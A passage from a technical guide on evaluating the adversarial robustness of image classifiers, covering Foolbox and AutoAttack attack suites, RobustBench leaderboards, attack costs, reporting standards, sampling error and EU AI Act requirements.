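Foolbox has none of AutoAttack's four attacks, but it has rough substitutes for three of them. PGD with restarts can replace APGD-CE, the loop over nine target classes from an earlier section can replace targeted APGD-DLR, and FMN, another minimum-norm attack, can replace FAB. Foolbox's Boundary Attack needs no gradients but minimises L2 distance, so it is a poor substitute for Square Attack under an L-infinity budget. It is simplest to run Square Attack from AutoAttack's own code.

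The program below runs three Foolbox attacks in sequence on a CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models.

```python
import foolbox as fb
from robustbench.data import load_cifar10
from robustbench.utils import load_model

net = load_model("Carmon2019Unlabeled", dataset="cifar10",
                 threat_model="Linf").eval()
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1))
images, labels = load_cifar10(n_examples=200)
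images, labels = images.to(fmodel.device), labels.to(fmodel.device)

suite = [fb.attacks.LinfBasicIterativeAttack(steps=100),
         fb.attacks.LinfPGD(rel_stepsize=0.1, steps=100).repeat(5),
         fb.attacks.LinfFMNAttack(steps=1000)]

left = (fmodel(images).argmax(-1) == labels).nonzero().flatten()
for attack in suite:
    if len(left) == 0:
        break
    _, _, success = attack(fmodel, images[left], labels[left],
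                           epsilons=8 / 255)
    left = left[~success]

print(len(left) / len(images))
```

`left` marks the images on which no attack has succeeded yet. The targeted loop can then run on `images[left]` and also remove any image on which it succeeds.

Such a home-made suite needs calibrating, which is easy on a model whose robustness has already been measured. RobustBench lists this model at 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set. A fair comparison requires running AutoAttack on the same 200 images, because the standard error on a sample that small is about 3.5 points. If the model classifies clearly more images correctly under the Foolbox suite than under AutoAttack, the suite is too weak to use on an unfamiliar model.

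### RobustBench

RobustBench also publishes leaderboards, each of which ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- Classifying an image doesn't involve solving an optimisation problem in a loop.

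Models that break these rules often stop standard attacks without being much harder to fool, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The rules therefore make the scores more trustworthy but exclude whole families of defences. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test is developed.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so the maintainers can repeat the evaluation. They temporarily accept scores without the model but mark them as unverified. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved on that model.

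*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models on four leaderboards and found none newer than 2024. The CIFAR-10 leader for L-infinity comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024), which studied how robustness grows with model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. The CIFAR-100 leader comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) and was also trained on synthetic images. The other two leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), which alters the activation functions of an already trained network to remove small variations of internal features around their average.

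| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | Wang et al. | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | – |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

The first two rows show RobustBench's rankings as of April 2026. The last two are from Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores. Those scores call for some caution because other attacks have since lowered MeanSparse's scores on both CIFAR L-infinity leaderboards. The best earlier results were 84.86% for L2, reported by Wang et al., and 59.56% for ImageNet, according to Amini et al.

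Robust accuracy has still improved a lot. Madry's CIFAR-10 model from 2018 scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard, almost 30 points below the current leader.

### The dispute over fixed suites

RobustBench's maintainers argue that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised. They believe a fixed suite gives accurate robustness estimates in most cases, given suitable limits on which models may enter. They also welcome lower robustness estimates from adaptive attacks.

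A fixed suite catches weak evaluations. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training based on single-step attacks. Its CIFAR-10 model kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Comparing the PGD figure with other models' AutoAttack scores would overrate the method by nearly nine points.

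For ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks have hardly improved on AutoAttack. Of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity, 16 have a lowest known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of these reductions come from adding the MultiTargeted attack, and none exceeds 0.13 points. These results suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of current attacks on such models, although the other 82 scores may have stood partly because few people tried to lower them.

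The remaining five reductions range from 0.37 to 11.1 points, and all five models contain an unusual component. One combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, two use MeanSparse, one contains a neural ODE (a layer defined by a differential equation), and one uses k-winners-take-all. On the k-winners-take-all model, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

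In four cases across the two CIFAR leaderboards, the defence modifies an existing robust model, so one can check whether the modification still helps after the correction:

| Modified model | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Original model, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on an older network, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
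| MeanSparse on Wang's network, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All four modifications seem to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under the best known attacks the modified models score below the networks they started from. The attack on MeanSparse was still APGD, but it replaced the new component's gradient with a smooth approximation. This makes sense because an operation that removes small variations has little or no gradient where it removes them. Adversarial examples made on the original network were enough against the neural ODE model. AutoAttack's warning appears next to the neural ODE entry but not the MeanSparse ones, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

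Corrections also spread slowly. In July 2026 Bunzel still named MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%.

Researchers can tune a defence against AutoAttack without intending to, and none of this shows that anyone did so deliberately. If researchers try 20 variants of a defence and publish the one with the best AutoAttack score, they favour variants that happen to obstruct these four attacks. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, which is one reason they invited outside evaluations. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence in the previous section shows how large the error can be.

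AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum test, as Croce and Hein also describe it. For a standard network with adversarial training, its result is probably within a few tenths of a point of what any current attack could achieve. A model with a new component also needs attacks aimed directly at that component. Until those have been run, an improvement of one or two points over the unmodified network is weak evidence that the component adds robustness.

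*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, uses a simpler test than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, making them hard to tell apart. A smaller perturbation budget would solve this problem better than a weaker attack, which may separate the models by how well they resist that attack rather than by how robust they are.

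### What each attack costs and adds

The cost of AutoAttack depends on how many images survive each stage. On Madry's CIFAR-10 model, about 87% of test images enter the first attack and about 45% enter the second. Nearly all of those go on to FAB and Square Attack. If each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass, the average cost per test image is roughly:

- 170 passes for APGD with cross-entropy
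- 810 for targeted APGD
- 800 for FAB
- 2,200 for Square Attack

FAB and Square Attack account for three quarters of the total but lower robust accuracy by at most 0.24 points, the gap between targeted APGD alone and the full suite. Similarly, targeted APGD alone came within 0.25 points of all four attacks together on each of the 13 most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255.

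FAB is the attack that researchers most often leave out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits it, describing it as much less effective than the rest, and also cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper argues that comparisons remain fair because every model gets the same test. That is reasonable for similar models, but a weaker suite overestimates some models more than others. FAB was the best single attack on Wang and Zhang's defence, where the full suite gave a score 2.8 points lower than targeted APGD did.

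Dropping Square Attack would save more computation, but it is the only one of the four attacks that works without gradients. A sensible compromise is to run targeted APGD on a subset of images while developing a model, then run all four attacks on the full test set for the final result.

Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the fixed suite with one that lets the user choose how much computation to use. They object that AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, does not indicate how much more a better attack might find, and does not let users trade accuracy against computation. Their suites use minimum-norm attacks, so one evaluation covers every perturbation budget. To build them, they started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per added pass, averaged over 17 models. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per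 image. The smallest L-infinity suite gives 800 passes to FMN and 3,200 to versions of APGD that search for the smallest perturbation.

They then tested the suites on 13 other models, using *AttackBench*'s optimality score. The table shows the number of these models on which each suite matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 passes at a single budget.

| Distance | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
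|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The new suites' advantage over AutoAttack looks real for L2. On one ImageNet model, the largest suite scored 98.4 and AutoAttack 93.7. For L-infinity, the differences are mostly a few tenths of a point, and the comparison slightly favours the new suites because the reference solution comes from the same pool of attacks, and because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between results at ten budgets.

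A more serious limitation is that every attack in the pool uses gradients, so the suites have no gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. The suites were built and tested on robust models, and results on those models are weak evidence of how well the suites would work on a model that masks its gradients. Anyone who uses them on a new kind of defence should add a gradient-free attack.

Talluri suggests screening a model for gradient masking before devoting computation to attacks. Part of the screen compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, with a gap of 0.15 as the threshold. Talluri tried it on ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. This is an easy test set because the leaderboard's entry rules already exclude many of the models most likely to mask their gradients.

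## What to report

Rauber and colleagues asked everyone who publishes a Foolbox result to state six things with it. Each one prevents a particular misunderstanding:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Foolbox version | PGD searches for the smallest working budget in version 2 but uses the budget the user supplies in version 3 |
| Input images | Some images are easier to attack than others, so two samples give different results for one model |
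| Attacks | A model with 50% robust accuracy under FGSM may have 0% under PGD |
| Settings that differ from the defaults | Ten steps of an attack look the same as 1,000 |
| Criterion | A result for random target classes looks like a result for any wrong class |
| Distance | A budget of 0.5 is normal for L2 on CIFAR-10, but under L-infinity it lets an attack turn any image grey |

For a fixed-budget attack in Foolbox 3, the report also has to give the budget and its units, for example "8/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1". The list omits the budget because most attacks in the first version of Foolbox searched for the smallest perturbation and didn't need one.

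The images need an exact description too. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, Foolbox's `samples` function switched most of its built-in images from JPG to PNG files in version 2.1.0, so "the first 16 sample images" can have different pixel values depending on the version. Listing each image's position in the public test set avoids this ambiguity.

### The full version number

Foolbox's version numbers have three parts, as in 3.3.4. Rauber and colleagues promised to raise the first part for changes that break old code, the second for new functions and other changes that can affect benchmark results, and the third for bug fixes that "do not affect benchmark results". Results from versions with the same first two parts would then be comparable.

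The developers didn't keep to this rule. The release notes, which Ecosyste.ms and Safety CLI reproduce, list these changes in versions where only the third part went up:

| Version | Changes |
|---|---|
| 3.0.2 and 3.0.3 | A bug fix for the Brendel–Bethge attack in each |
| 3.3.1 | A "serious bug fix" for the salt-and-pepper attack, which adds black and white specks until the model errs |
| 3.3.2 | A bug fix for HopSkipJump, an attack that needs no gradients; AdamPGD and the Pointwise Attack added |
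| 3.3.3 | A bug fix for AdamPGD, which had not been using Adam; a check that inputs lie within the bounds |
| 3.3.4 | MI-FGSM added, along with the wrapper that averages over random passes |

Two people who both report "AdamPGD, Foolbox 3.3" may therefore have run different algorithms. The release notes don't give the size of these effects, so checking whether an older result still holds requires running the attack again.

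The version number can also be wrong. The only change listed for version 3.0.4 is "Fixed the version number", so a program that read the number from an earlier version may have recorded the wrong one. An archived file is a safer reference. The research archive Zenodo holds a copy of version 3.3.2, *bethgelab/foolbox* by Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), with a checksum that lets anyone confirm they have the same file.

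### Every setting, including the defaults

Reporting only the non-default settings is enough only if the defaults never change. DDN takes 10 steps by default in Foolbox's documentation for version 3.0.2 and 100 in the current documentation. It starts with a budget of 1 and changes it by 5% at each step. The first step raises the budget to 1.05, because the original image isn't adversarial yet, and the other nine can lower it only to 0.66. With 100 steps, Rony and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 0.133 on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. The old default would have made that model look about five times as robust, although "DDN with default settings" would have accurately described either run.

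A few lines of code record the settings of an attack, whether or not the user changed them:

```python
import torch

torch.manual_seed(0)
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(rel_stepsize=0.1, steps=100)
print(fb.__version__, torch.__version__)
print(type(attack).__name__, vars(attack))
```

Evaluators have to add the loss and the number of restarts to the report by hand, since neither is a setting of `LinfPGD`. Carlini and colleagues also want a report to explain how evaluators chose the settings. The attack was at least partly adapted to the defence if the evaluators tried five step sizes on the defended model and kept the best, but not if they copied the settings from an older paper.

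Reporting the random seed lets readers repeat a run with the same software and hardware, but results from several seeds are more informative because they show how much the result varies by chance. Even with a fixed seed, some images can change class between runs. According to Foolbox's 1.4.0 release notes, rounding can make a normally deterministic model vary very close to the decision boundary, which is where minimum-norm attacks finish. Classifying the saved adversarial images again shows how many are affected.

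Batch size is easy to forget to report, but it can affect an attack's results. Before version 2.4.0, Foolbox computed wrong gradients for PyTorch models when DeepFool attacked more than one image at a time. According to the current documentation, images in the same batch can slightly influence each other in the Boundary Attack.

The last setting to report is the total number of model calls. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes together, so PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts uses about 2,000 passes per image for each perturbation budget. If the attack averages each gradient over 20 random passes, the total is about 40,000. Without this number, a reader can't tell whether a new attack is better or just ran for longer.

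### Images that are wrong from the start

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack fools it on 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45% if the evaluators divide by all 1,000 images and 50% if they divide by the 900. The attack's success rate is 55% over all the images, counting the 100 that the model already misclassified as successes, and 50% over the 900. Both denominators are correct, and papers use both for each measure.

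The average distance depends on how misclassified images are counted. Version 2 of Foolbox didn't attack an image that the model already misclassified, and returned it with a distance of zero. If 100 of 1,000 images are misclassified and the other 900 have an average distance of 0.5, including the zeros lowers the average to 0.45. Carlini and colleagues mention another convention, in which an adversarial example is any changed image that the model classifies differently from the original. Under that convention, an attack that corrects one of the model's mistakes counts as a success.

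Users get confused about whether initially misclassified images are excluded. One question in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bethgelab/foolbox issues and pull requests* is titled "Are the wrong classified images sorted out?" Dividing by all images is the simplest convention, because robust accuracy at a budget of zero then equals clean accuracy. Readers can convert between the conventions if a report also gives the clean accuracy and the number of images.

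### Sampling error

Most evaluations attack only a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives the attack, the standard error is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For a robust accuracy of 50%, the margin is ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3.1 with 1,000, and ±1 with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all of 100 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true robust accuracy could still be as high as 3%.

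Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest. Suppose model A withstands the attack on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 500. With a separate sample for each model, the margin for the difference would be ±4.4 points, so A's 2-point lead could easily be chance. With the same images for both, suppose only A withstands the attack on 40 and only B on 20. The models have the same outcome on the other 940, so the difference comes entirely from those 60. The margin falls to ±1.5 points, and A's lead is probably real. Readers can calculate this smaller margin only if both evaluations include the result for each image.

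The margin of error accounts for the choice of images but not for the weakness of the attack. Mosbach and colleagues' first result for logit squeezing was 70.6%, with a margin of ±2.8 points, but their strongest attack lowered it to 5.0%.

### A curve instead of one number

A report needs a curve of robust accuracy over perturbation budgets, because the ranking of models can change with the budget. Cinà and colleagues argue that attacks should also be compared across budgets, since an attack that does well at one budget may do poorly at others.

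Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which can expose errors by showing impossible results. On MNIST, for example, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. A median adversarial distance above 9 must therefore be a mistake, since replacing each digit with that other image would give a smaller median.

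The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which readers need because a defence that lowers it from 95% to 70% may be useless where attacks are rare, however robust it is. If the defence can reject suspicious images, the report also needs to show how many ordinary images it rejects at each threshold.

Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or median distance as the best single number to report for a minimum-norm attack. The report then has to include the distance assigned to failed attacks. If that distance is infinite, the median is the better choice because it stays finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail.

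### Code and models

Carlini and colleagues ask for the source code and trained model as well as a written description, because no description is complete and re-implementing a defence from its paper takes a lot of time. They mention that Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to rebuild the defences from ICLR 2018 as to attack them.

The published model has to be the one that produced the results, which was not the case for adversarial logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest publishing a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a single input. Developers usually write code to evaluate thousands of images quickly, which makes it harder for others to see what the defence does to one image.

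A report that compares a new defence with older ones should give the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each older defence. If a defence's inventors reported 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the correct figure is 80%.

### One result, reported twice

Here is an invented result in its shortest form:

> The model has a robust accuracy of 48.7%.

And here is the same result in full:

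| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with public code and weights |
| Images | The first 1,000 in the test set |
| Criterion | Any wrong class |
| Attacker's knowledge | The complete model, including its weights |
| Distance and units | L-infinity, for pixel values between 0 and 1 |
| Software | Foolbox 3.3.4, PyTorch 2.5.1, batches of 100 |
| First attack | `LinfPGD` with cross-entropy, 100 steps of 0.1ε, ten random starts, seed 0 |
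| Second attack | `LinfPGD` targeted at each of the nine wrong classes, 100 steps of 0.1ε, one random start per class, seed 0 |
| Third attack | Square Attack from AutoAttack's code, 5,000 model calls, seed 0 |
| Model calls | At most about 8,800 passes per image and budget |
| Counting rule | An image is robust if the model classifies it correctly and all three attacks fail |
| Clean accuracy | 83.1% |
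| Robust accuracy by budget | 72.4% at 2/255, 62.0% at 4/255, 48.7% at 8/255, 19.5% at 16/255, 0% at 64/255 |
| Margin of error at 8/255 | ±3.1 points |
| Added effect of each attack at 8/255 | 51.9% after the first, 48.9% after the second, 48.7% after the third |
| Convergence at 8/255 | 48.6% with 200 steps instead of 100 |

The short version would also fit an undefended model attacked with a single step at a tiny budget. It also leaves unclear whether 48.7% is a share of all images or only of those the model classifies correctly without an attack. The full version shows that it is a share of all images, and a reader who prefers the other convention can divide 48.7 by 83.1 to get 58.6%.

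A reader can see that the distance and budget match RobustBench's but the attacks and the number of images don't, so a fair comparison with its leaderboard still requires running AutoAttack. To check for gradient masking, the reader can look at Square Attack, which fooled the model on only two images that had survived the gradient-based attacks. Doubling the number of steps changed the result for only one image, so longer runs of the same attacks would probably change little.

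### Official guidance in 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirement to these dates.

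The Act uses the word "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. *Article 15*, a summary on the European Commission's AI Act help site, separates resilience to errors and faults from cybersecurity and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. This matters because, under the amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system now also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

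Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an attack, distance, budget or number of steps. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and the amendment requires the Commission to request technical standards "without undue delay". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a weak attack may be invalid.

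Two other widely cited documents don't prescribe a standard attack with fixed settings either. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks and defences and defines common terms. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is an overview of assessment methods. The second part covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network instead of attacking it. Companies therefore have to choose their own attacks and settings, and an outside assessor can judge those choices only if the test report lists them.
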